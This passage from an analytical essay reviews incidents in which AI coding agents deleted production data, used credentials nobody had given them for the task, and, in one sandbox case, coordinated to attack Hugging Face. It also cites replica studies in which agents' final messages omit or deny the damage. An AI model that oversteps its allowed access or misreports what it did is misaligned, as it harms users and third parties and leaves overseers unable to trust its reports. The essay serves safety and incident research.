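The researchers then changed one thing at a time in the replicas that each model failed most often. Adding a warning that named both the danger and its consequence after each tool result reduced the rate of harm for all five models. The rate fell to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was as high as 62% for other models. Repeating the user's rule left the rate at 67% to 80%, which fits Lemkin's experience with instructions in capital letters.

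Requiring confirmation prevented all the harm, but the "user" was a program that approved only what the task called for. A real user would probably approve more, since Claude Code's users approve well over 90% of the prompts they see.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most widely covered incident in Wang and colleagues' catalogue happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were meant to be isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, later read the agents' messages and session records. It found that some agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat through OpenAI's internal store of software packages. There they noticed agents from other sandboxes.

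One agent opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. According to Hugging Face, the agents gained access to some of its private datasets and to credentials for its services, and over one weekend they spread to several of its computer clusters.

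The agents reached another company's live systems, although this was not a coding task that went wrong. The evidence is also better than in most of the other cases because both companies published accounts and an outside investigator read the original messages.

The replica tested only the first step, in which agents start using a channel nobody assigned to them. Of 35 agents that couldn't finish their task, 11 posted requests for help on a shared board. When the configuration listed a read-only copy of the board instead, none of 70 agents posted. In another set of runs, 39 of 50 agents that lacked a key they needed posted despite a written rule against messaging other workers. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring that was not in the original reports, so the two sets can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues advise removing shared services from the sandbox.

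A case from September 2026 resembles the PocketOS incident more closely. According to Wang and colleagues, an OpenAI agent got into health portals run by the Australian government, including one for Medicare statistics, and the government began to investigate. In the replica, a browser had a saved login for a restricted area, and the models used it in 14 of 15 runs. Like Crane's token, the login was accessible to the agent, but nobody had provided it for the task.

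### How organisations respond

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to AI incidents of all kinds, from chatbots that gave customers wrong information to lawyers who cited invented cases. They started with an MIT list that sorts 831 recommended safety measures into 23 types. They then took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract the reported responses. Based on those responses, they added nine types that MIT's list lacked or did not separate, including investigation, court action and denial. The model then assigned up to five labels to each of 6,893 entries with a reported response.

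| Reported response | Share of those entries, across the three databases |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation or market restrictions | 13–16% |
| Training and support for people | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

The taxonomy has no separate category for correcting the fault. Both types in its "Corrective and Restrictive Actions" category are restrictions, and repairs are spread over several other categories. The closest type is incident response and recovery, which appears in 31% of classified entries from the AI Incident Database and 28% of those from AIAAIC, another public collection. It covers containing the harm and restoring service, so Lemkin's rollback would fit there, but Replit's separation of databases would probably belong elsewhere.

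These percentages exclude the 29% of entries with no reported response. They also count an announcement the same as a finished change. Railway's 48-hour soft delete and its promise to "take another look" at access tokens would both count as responses, although only the soft delete protects data. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that news reports seldom cover internal engineering work. Lawsuits and fines are much more visible, but most of the useful changes in the five cases came from internal engineering work.

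Denial is almost certainly more common than 3–4%, because a company that stays silent about an incident rarely generates a news article. The taxonomy also does not count a company as in denial if it disputes technical claims while correcting the problem, which might exclude Amazon's two rebuttals. However, the model labelled entries using only the category names, without the taxonomy's rules. It labelled one entry as denial because an executive had told a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you."

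### Surveys about AI-related outages

Surveys can cover incidents that never became public. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had a production incident or outage "linked to" its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging software. In July and August 2026, it covered 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies that build mission-critical software on complex codebases. Outages matter a great deal at such companies, and they have unusually good reasons to want debugging tools.

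The question is easy to answer yes to, because a leader could count an outage that an AI tool caused, one in which a model had written some of the code, or one in which an engineer had followed a model's bad advice. It also covers the whole organisation over six months, so one small incident leads to the same answer as twenty serious ones.

The 81% figure is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code. Suppose AI writes a quarter of a company's changes, and these are as reliable as the rest. If the company has six incidents in six months, each caused by one change, the chance that at least one involves AI-written code is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. Undo's result would therefore be unsurprising even if AI had not increased the number of outages. To show an increase, the survey would need to compare incident rates for AI-written and human-written changes.

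Other vendors have published similar figures. Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* reports that 89% of engineering organisations have had an AI-related production incident. Qodo commissioned the polling company Censuswide to survey 500 American engineers and engineering leaders for the report. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report*, 78% of respondents report more incidents when AI-generated code ships. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026*, which draws on responses from 200 operations leaders, reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production.

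The recommendations in these reports tend to match what the companies sell. Qodo sells automated code review and recommends investing in automated verification, while New Relic sells monitoring software and reports that 96% of leaders consider this kind of monitoring essential. The respondents may be right about their problems, but their answers are estimates. None of these headline figures separates the effect of AI from that of releasing more code.

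### Incidents that go unreported or get the wrong cause

Stokel-Walker reports that 93% of the leaders Undo surveyed said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the root cause of a problem. The Agent Incident Registry has 36 records of people acting on an AI system's output. Even if the survey figure is too high, it suggests that bad advice from AI is far more common than the public record shows.

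Public collections also lack cases where a safeguard worked. If deletion protection like Grigorev's blocks an agent's command, the engineer may not even mention it to colleagues, let alone report it publicly. Kumar and colleagues point out that without such cases, their records can't be used to judge how well any control works.

The opposite mistake is to blame AI for something people did. Wang and colleagues found a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Only two of the 253 reports, including this one, conflicted with their sources, although another seven remained unconfirmed. The researchers also corrected 76 records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name.

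The stated cause of an incident can match its source and still be wrong, because the most detailed source is often the company or the victim. Agents' messages can also mislead investigators. In the replicas, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. A team that trusts such a message may look for the fault elsewhere or not realise anything has gone wrong.

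To test an explanation properly, outsiders need the model's version, its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the tool results it received just before the harmful action. Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely include these details. Even Grigorev's detailed postmortem lacks a full session log.

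## What incident research says about causes and fixes

Wang and colleagues gave each incident in their catalogue a single cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. Many researchers who study accidents would object to naming any single cause. Most of this accident research is about hospitals, aircraft and chemical plants, and some is more than forty years old, but it offers a standard for judging how a team responds to an incident.

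In 2016 someone at a processing plant in Atchison, Kansas, connected a road tanker to the wrong point. Acid from the tanker flowed into a tank of bleach, and the reaction sent a toxic cloud over the town. *Beyond "root cause: human error"* (2026), a page about training offered by the consultancy Human Reliability, calls the mistake a simple slip and says 11,000 people were affected. The consultancy says one reason the outcome was so bad was that staff had locked away emergency respirators because of a shift change.

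### Latent conditions

One response to an error is to blame whoever made it. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, calls this the person approach, which attributes errors to forgetfulness, inattention or moral weakness. He prefers a system approach, which focuses on the conditions people work under and on building defences that prevent errors or limit their effects.

Reason separates active failures from latent conditions. RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, defines active failures as unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system. Latent conditions are weaknesses in how an organisation designs or manages the system, such as too few staff or poor equipment. Reason compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. At Atchison, connecting the tanker was the active failure. The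 fill point that accepted the wrong hose and the locked-away respirators were latent conditions that had hurt no one until the day of the slip.

A latent condition exists before the accident, so a team can look for it in advance. PocketOS could have found its over-powerful access token before an agent did. RCEMLearning recommends near-miss reports for finding latent conditions, and software teams could use them too.

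### The case against a single root cause

Richard Cook, a doctor, went further than Reason in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short essay of 18 points. He argues that hospitals, power grids and similar systems always contain flaws, but keep working because they have spare capacity and people work around the problems. A disaster happens only when several small failures combine, each of them necessary and none sufficient alone. Cook therefore considers it "fundamentally wrong" to call one of them the root cause, and thinks doing so mostly satisfies a social need to blame something specific. He wrote about medicine, but Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail: A WebOps Perspective* calls the essay required reading for people who run web infrastructure.

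If an accident has no single cause, investigators must have some other basis for choosing which one to name. Slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF show an accident as a chain of five events, any of which could be called the root cause. Investigators usually choose the operator's action or a broken part, because those are events and easy to find. The chain doesn't include commercial pressure or a badly designed control panel.

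Investigators therefore often give the name "root cause" to the point where they stopped asking why. If investigators at Atchison had stopped once they knew the wrong hose was connected, they would have retrained the person who connected it. If they had asked why the wrong hose fitted, they might have changed the fittings, and if they had asked why nobody noticed that risk, they might have changed how the plant checks its unloading area.

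The "five whys", a common technique in which investigators keep asking why, doesn't solve this. Peerally and colleagues (2016) argue that it favours a simple story in which one thing leads to the next, and so hides causes that acted together. In *The Field Guide*, a book on investigating human error, Dekker also warns that broad psychological labels hide more than they explain. The Replit agent used such a label when it said it had "panicked", even if the word could apply to a model.

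Cook points out that hindsight makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. He describes every action by someone running a complex system as a gamble, including the many that turn out well. Alexey Grigorev's approval of `terraform destroy` looks reckless to a reader who knows which state file was in the folder, but Grigorev didn't know that when he approved the command.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In her account, managers, other people and software all work to keep a process within safe limits, each using a model of the process and feedback about it. An accident happens when these controls fail to enforce a limit, which is possible even if every component works as designed. Terraform, for instance, did what its state file specified, but Grigorev's understanding of that file was a few minutes out of date.

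Investigators using CAST, Nancy Leveson's method for analysing accidents, ask what limit each person or device should have enforced, what information it had and why its action made sense at the time. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns of "root cause seduction", the illusion of control that comes from having found the cause. Organisations that fall for it fix symptoms and keep having the same accident.

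Such an analysis takes longer than naming a culprit, but a team that analyses accidents more deeply can learn more from fewer of them, according to Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, which summarises Leveson's handbook on CAST. That seems plausible for a team with several similar incidents, but a small company with one outage and a long list of other work may not have the time.

### Choosing what to fix

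If Cook is right that each factor was necessary for an accident, removing any one of them would have prevented it. I think this means a team can choose what to repair without finding the true cause. It needs a factor that it can remove reliably and with reasonable effort and expense, preferably one that could contribute to other accidents as well.

Cook doubts the value of blocking the last step before an accident. He argues that a system's hidden flaws keep changing, so an identical accident is already very unlikely, and that each new safeguard makes the system more complex. His argument about repeat accidents doesn't hold in every case, since two Railway customers lost production data through the same type of request eleven days apart. His concern about complexity holds up better, because safeguards do cause new problems. Railway's later 48-hour delay confused a customer into deleting the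 same volumes repeatedly.

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a guide written by a panel of experts, takes a more practical approach. It also objects to the term "root cause analysis" because the term implies a single cause. The panel kept the term because hospitals were used to it, but added "and action", which makes the abbreviation RCA2, or "RCA squared".

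The panel accepts that hospitals can't fix everything and advises them to rank hazards by how severe and how likely the harm could be. A close call that hurt nobody may therefore deserve attention before an accident that injured someone. The panel wants investigators to suggest the most effective actions they can think of, regardless of cost. Senior managers then decide whether each action is worth taking and record their reasons if they reject it.

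RCA2 also rules out "human error" as a root cause. If a well-trained, well-meaning person made a mistake in ordinary working conditions, someone else probably will too. Disciplining or retraining that person doesn't prevent others from making the same mistake, and the effect of training more people fades as staff leave and forget the event.

Some of the guide's rules would be unusual in a software company. The investigating team interviews the people involved in the event but doesn't include them. Grigorev could hardly have followed this rule on a one-person project, but Railway and PocketOS could have. Every action also needs one named person responsible for it, a deadline and at least one measurement. The panel distinguishes between measuring whether staff carried out an action and whether it worked. For a new hand gel dispenser, a hospital might watch 100 encounters between staff and patients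 to see whether staff use the gel, and separately count infections. Amazon has published neither kind of figure for its 90-day reset.

### The action hierarchy

The best-known part of RCA2 is a ranking of corrective actions, mainly by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed the ranking in 2001 from a similar one that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

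| Strength | How the actions work | Examples in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Change the equipment, building or process, or force the safe choice | Tubes that only fit the correct connector; fewer steps in a process; one model of medication pump throughout a hospital |
| Intermediate | Make mistakes less likely or easier to catch, but still rely partly on people | Two nurses who calculate a dose independently; software alerts about drug interactions; checklists; extra staff at busy times |
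| Weaker | Rely on people to notice, remember or comply | A second person who reviews a calculation; warning labels; new policies; training |

At Atchison, fittings that fit only the correct hose would have been a stronger action. A label on each fill point or a memo telling drivers to take care would have been a weaker one.

The guide rates a check as an intermediate action when two nurses each calculate a dose from scratch, and as a weaker action when one nurse reviews another's calculation. The panel doesn't explain why, but a reviewer who has already seen an answer is presumably more likely to agree with it. Most code review is of the weaker kind, because the reviewer reads a finished change.

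The guide also puts visible involvement by leaders in the "stronger" group, although no machine enforces it. Examples include buying needed equipment and making sure that staffing matches the workload. Leaders' involvement seems to be there because they control whether the other actions happen, but it fits the table's definition less well than a connector does.

The panel sees some value in weaker actions. Staff often need training or a policy to know what their employer expects, and a warning may have to do until engineers can change the equipment. But the panel says each review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action, because weaker ones alone are unlikely to bring lasting improvement.

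### What hospitals actually choose

Hospitals mostly choose weaker actions. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) studied 302 analyses of serious events at a 750-bed American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed solutions. The abstract gives a total of 731 solutions, but the paper's results and percentages are based on 499. Training was the most common at 20%, followed by process changes (19.6%) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2%). Changes to the physical environment made up 4.8% and changes to computer systems 4.6%.

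In one case a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written" and that human error was a factor. Their solution was to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. The hospital recorded 25 cases of objects left in patients over eight years. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that such events kept happening because the solutions were poor.

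They may be right, but the repeats don't prove it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases over the whole study period is roughly one in 11,000 operations. Better solutions might have prevented most of those cases or only a few. The data also don't show whether staff carried out the solutions, and even good solutions wouldn't prevent repeats if nobody implemented them.

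Other researchers have classified recommendations with versions of the Veterans Affairs ranking. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) covered every analysis of the most serious type of event in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) did the same for two years of serious events in Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes.

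| | Victoria | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 227 | 214 |
| Recommendations | 1,137 | 760 |
| Strong | 8% | 2% |
| Medium | 44% | 15% |
| Weak | 48% | 82% |

In Victoria, 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation at all. In Hong Kong, training and education alone made up 61% of recommendations.

Differing definitions may explain part of the large gap in the middle row. Kwok and colleagues borrowed some categories from the Australian study and count reviewing or improving a policy as medium, whereas RCA2 ranks a new policy as weaker. Work on policies, guidelines and documentation was one of the two most frequent types of recommendation in Victoria, so a stricter definition might move much of Victoria's 44% down a level. The share of strong recommendations is small in both places.

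The Hong Kong reports suggest one reason investigators recommend so much training. Investigators attributed 30% of the root causes to staff violating a policy or guideline. A violation is supposed to be deliberate, but Kwok and colleagues found that many of these reports described people who had forgotten a step or weren't aware of the situation. Investigators who think someone chose to break a rule will naturally recommend reminding people of it. They also had little help in looking further, since the hospital authority had last run central training in root cause analysis in 2009.

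Spending more time on recommendations may also help. A group of hospitals in Toronto increased the time for recommendations in each review meeting from five or ten minutes to at least 30. They also gave meeting leaders a guide to a similar hierarchy and made other changes to the process. *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* (Lan, Weatherby and colleagues, 2025) reports that recommendations aimed at the system rose from 16% to 30% of the total. The study couldn't show that this reduced harm to patients, because the hospitals were making other safety changes in the same period and its statistical chart didn't show a sustained shift.

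Hibbert writes in *Independent investigation needed into hospital failures* that Victoria has improved too, with a third of analyses there now including strong recommendations. He calls this a major improvement on two years earlier. The improvement looks smaller compared with his own study, in which about 27% of analyses from 2010 to 2015 had at least one strong recommendation.

### How far to trust the hierarchy

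None of these studies tests whether stronger actions prevent more accidents. They use the hierarchy to grade recommendations, so a finding that most are weak depends on the hierarchy being right. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that no trials had tested whether root cause analysis, or the solutions it produces, work. An earlier study by their team did rate how effective different types of solution are, but the ratings were judgements by front-line staff and safety experts.

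*Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2017) makes the fullest case against ranking actions this way. The study examined 42 safety measures that teams in four British hospitals had planned after looking for hazards without waiting for an accident. Of these, 35 were weak by the standard industrial hierarchy. Liberati and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy may not suit hospitals, though the result could also mean that hospitals are bad at designing safety measures.

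Their main complaint is that the hierarchy ranks actions by type, not quality. "Training" can mean a lecture or a realistic group exercise, and the two won't have the same effect. RCA2 partly accounts for this by rating training with simulations as intermediate. The hierarchy also doesn't account for whether an action fits the hazard. If people make a mistake because they don't know a procedure, teaching it may work better than new equipment. And a supposedly strong measure can fail if managers don't support it or staff find ways around it.

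Some researchers would rather drop the ranking of corrective actions and judge each action by how it is supposed to work against a particular hazard. *Beyond the corrective action hierarchy* (Wood and Wiegmann, 2020) keeps a ranking but bases it on how much an action changes the system.

These objections weaken the hierarchy as a scoring system more than they weaken the idea behind it. No trial is needed to show that a tired driver can't connect a hose to the wrong tank if it physically doesn't fit. The ranking is less certain when an action only reduces the chance of a mistake, and a well-designed checklist may well work better than clumsy software in those cases.

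Software teams can test some of this more easily than hospitals can. In Wang and colleagues' replicas, removing the condition blamed for an incident prevented nearly all the harm, while repeating the user's rule helped far less. This fits the hierarchy. But a specific warning could work much better than the repeated rule, which supports Liberati and colleagues' point that actions of the same type can differ greatly in quality. The warning's effect also varied between models, so a team would have to retest it whenever it changed models.

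### Why people supervise automation poorly

Many responses to agent failures ask a person to watch the agent more closely. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this tends to disappoint. The paper is mainly about factories and power plants where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed to monitor them and step in when necessary.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also stop checking a system properly once it has worked well for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge notes that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

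Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking an operator to monitor an automatic system. A company installs the system because it makes decisions better or faster than a person, so the operator can't check each decision as quickly and as well. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which is why she calls full monitoring an impossible task.

Operators also become less able to take over, because their skills and their detailed knowledge of what the process is doing at that moment fade without use. In the plants she studied, manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. An automatic system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which leaves the operator with a much worse problem.

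Bainbridge's argument doesn't apply perfectly to coding agents, because an agent can wait at an approval prompt for as long as the user likes, while a chemical process keeps running as the operator thinks. But waiting uses up the time the agent was supposed to save, and approving prompt after prompt then becomes like filling in the log. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is probably what Bainbridge would have expected.

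Several of her remedies still seem useful. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If a process is simple and cheap to stop, it should stop by itself when something goes wrong. If people must monitor the computer's decisions, the computer should make them at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. She also wanted operators to control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or else to practise on simulators. Similarly, software engineers could occasionally restore a database themselves so that they know how to do it during an incident.

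Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained. It added one from cloud computing, where cheap resources can make systems less dependable because developers bypass company procedures to get them.

These findings don't justify removing people wherever possible. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists too often treat human variability as a liability, although training, procedures and automation would rarely work without it. Cook likewise credits people with creating safety from moment to moment. Jason Lemkin recovered his data because he tried a rollback that no rule required and that the agent had told him was impossible.

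Researchers disagree about how much safety engineers have neglected this. Erik Hollnagel contrasts conventional safety work, which he calls Safety-I, with "Safety-II", which studies how things usually go right. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, replies that Hollnagel's account of conventional practice bears little or no resemblance to what engineers have done for at least 70 years. For a team with a coding agent, the two positions may differ little in practice, because the team can keep the agent from deleting a database and also give an engineer the access and practice needed to repair one.

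### When agents respond to the incident

Some people now want agents to handle outages themselves. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on this idea, proposes that agents respond first to every alert, fix what they can and call a person only when a problem is new to them. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects that some teams will try this and that it will work in many cases, but he worries about what happens when it doesn't.

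In Hochstein's scenario, agents can't fix a complicated failure, but they keep trying instead of calling anyone, and their repairs make things worse. By the time people get involved, they have to understand the original fault, everything the agents have changed and what the agents might do next. Hochstein can even imagine engineers fighting agents that keep repeating a failed repair.

He reasons from control systems in general. A system that can handle many situations has to be complex, and the more complex it is, the harder its behaviour is to predict. He cites the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where complex automation behaved in ways people didn't expect. He thinks agents add a further difficulty because they don't pursue goals as a colleague would, and he gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. He doubts that more capable models will be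 easier to predict.

Hochstein is making a forecast and offers no figures for how often this might happen. Human engineers also make outages worse with bad repairs, so agents could occasionally do the same and still improve things overall. Tane's plan would avoid the scenario if agents reliably recognised problems they couldn't handle, but the known incidents give some reason to doubt that they will. The deletion at PocketOS was an attempted repair, and so was Kiro's at Amazon, according to the Financial Times' sources. Both happened on systems far simpler than the ones Hochstein has in mind.

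Bainbridge's work suggests that the people called in would struggle because they would arrive without knowing the system's current state, and would be out of practice if agents had been handling the ordinary outages. Limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt would bring them in earlier. They would also need a way to cut off the agent's access that works even if the agent doesn't obey a command to stop.

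## Which responses reached the causes

Most of the teams in the five cases changed several things at once, so a year without incidents afterwards can't show which change helped. It is more useful to ask which contributing factor each change removed, and whether the change works without anyone having to remember it. The patient safety panel's hierarchy helps with the second question by grading actions as stronger, intermediate or weaker. The panel wrote it with hospitals in mind, so applying it to software takes some judgement, and a few of the grades below could be one level higher or lower.

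A change can work by preventing the harmful act or by limiting the damage. The hierarchy is mostly about prevention.

| Case | Contributing factor | Response | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr on Replit | Development and live use shared a database | Separate databases | Prevents | Stronger |
| SaaStr on Replit | The freeze was only a written instruction | Planning mode | Prevents while the user stays in it | Intermediate |
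| Sketch | The model retyped code to move it | Clipboard for exact copies | Prevents if the model uses it | Intermediate |
| Amazon, Cost Explorer | A role had too many permissions | Peer review for production access | May prevent | Weaker |
| Amazon, shopping site | One change skipped approval, and an engineer followed bad advice | Two reviewers, documentation and audits for 90 days | May prevent | Weaker |
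| DataTalks.Club | One command could delete the database | Deletion protection | Prevents | Stronger |
| DataTalks.Club | The backups disappeared with the database | Nightly copies outside Terraform | Limits | Intermediate |
| DataTalks.Club | The agent ran Terraform commands | Grigorev runs them himself | Prevents while he keeps to it | Intermediate |
| PocketOS | The API erased volumes at once | 48-hour soft delete | Limits | Stronger |
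| PocketOS | A token for managing web addresses could delete volumes | Promise of a clearer choice | None yet | None |

Narrowing Amazon's role would also earn the top grade, if the company did it.

### Instructions and training

The easiest response is to try to change how the model behaves. A team can write a firmer rule or give the agent better documentation, and a company that makes models can train them to be more cautious. Jason Lemkin repeated his code freeze instruction in capital letters. Replit gave its agent the full documentation, and OpenAI changed both Codex's standing instructions and its safety training after the file deletions of summer 2026. These changes make mistakes less likely, but the agent can still make them.

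Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how often agents do more than the user asked. In one test, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that holds two junk files, some project files and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In the paper's example, three of the four products deleted the credentials.

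Across 500 tasks and about 7,500 runs, the agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on this work, reports overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Both benchmarks set traps, so neither figure measures how often agents overstep in ordinary work. But they show that agents can overstep without an attacker, a trick question or an unusual request.

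Agents overstepped less often when they had a written statement of what they were allowed to touch. On 76 hand-picked tasks, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 17.1% of runs without such a statement and in none with one. With Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 15.8% to 3.9%. But when Qu and colleagues varied the tasks more widely, the statement lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. Listing what is allowed seems to help a lot in some situations and hardly at all in others, and a team won't know in advance which kind it is in.

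Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of defence in their replicas of real incidents. Instructions and warning labels were the least reliable, and harm still occurred in 26 of 198 runs. Two of the five models accounted for 21 of those 26 runs, so a rule that works with one model may fail when a team switches to another.

Training has a better record. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replicas it could run, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models tested before it. Models do stop making particular mistakes, but differences between the five main models explained only 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between the replicas explained 75%. A team will probably gain more from changing its setup than from switching between current models.

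A written instruction gets the weaker grade, for the same reason as a memo to staff. Training a model deserves an intermediate grade, even though RCA2 puts most staff training in the bottom group, because the effect reaches every user and doesn't fade when employees leave. The main weakness of training a model is that people give better models more work, and a company that halves the error rate but doubles the number of tasks has as many incidents as before.

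### Approval and review

With approval and review, a person or a second model checks the agent's decision before it takes effect. Amazon relied on this more than anyone else in the five cases, and Alexey Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan himself. Review gives someone a chance to notice the conditions behind an incident, but it doesn't remove any of them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the company later reported 97%. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention, because testers refused only 13.6% of them.

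Developers' own accounts support this. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could pick several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

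According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. 62% of users have switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

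Even an attentive user may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most commercial products show only the bare command on one line, which is about the least informative option. Similarly, Grigorev could not tell from `terraform destroy` alone what it would delete, because that depended on the state file.

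Reviewers of finished code also relax with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient toward all code. The agents' code may have improved, which would make some of the extra approvals correct. Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly, but they think the drop in comments fits habit better than justified trust.

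Some evidence is more favorable to human oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of each command. Having the agent stop and ask can also help. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks turned off, but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also finished slightly more tasks than the other products tested, though its figures exclude runs that timed out.

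Confirmation also reduces how much work gets finished. In Wang and colleagues' replicas, where a perfect simulated user prevented all the harm, GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. A team with an ordinary reviewer would lose some work and also get less protection than the simulated user gave.

Claude Code's automatic reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a plausible argument like the one Grigorev accepted. The reviewer is supposed to block an agent that meets a login error and starts searching files for other tokens, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded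 that the user had agreed to the action.

Most human review belongs in the weaker group, like other review of finished work. An automatic reviewer that judges the action afresh is closer to the intermediate group. The case for keeping human review is that a person can catch a mistake nobody foresaw, whereas an enforced limit only blocks what someone thought to forbid. People probably review best when they have only a few decisions to make and enough context for each, as Claude Code's users do when they review plans.

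### Narrower permissions and separation

Least privilege is the response most obviously missing from the five cases. Railway still has no token that can only manage web addresses, and Amazon talked about peer review instead of access roles.

An Amazon team has since described an agent with a narrower role. The agent in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is built on Kiro, investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro itself, and has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis within 14 minutes, and an engineer decided what to do about it. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, so the team loses little by restricting it. The article promotes Kiro and gives no rate of wrong diagnoses. An agent with this role could not have deleted Cost Explorer, though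 it could still give an engineer bad advice.

I would grade a narrow role as stronger because it works whether or not anyone is paying attention, but the right limits are hard to choose. In Wang and colleagues' replicas, checks in the tools, such as narrow credentials, spending caps and lists of forbidden actions, reduced harm to 26 of 730 runs. When the researchers changed the scenario so that the same harm took a slightly different form, it occurred in 98 of 352 runs. A list of forbidden commands is therefore much weaker than a credential that doesn't work on the production database.

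Separation goes further by leaving the agent no way to reach live systems, which removes the main factor behind the SaaStr loss. Replit did this for databases. Grigorev did a small part of it by giving his new site its own Terraform project, but he kept development and production in one AWS account.

Separating development from production is one of the stronger actions, provided the credentials are separate too, which they weren't at PocketOS. It doesn't protect against faulty code that people later release, as happened at Sketch.

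Some jobs do have to happen in production. Nobody can repair a broken live service from a test environment, and the Cost Explorer outage reportedly began as a repair. For this work, a team can give the agent read-only access and let a person or a conventional program make the change. This is slower, so people will want to skip it during an outage.

### Tools without the dangerous operation

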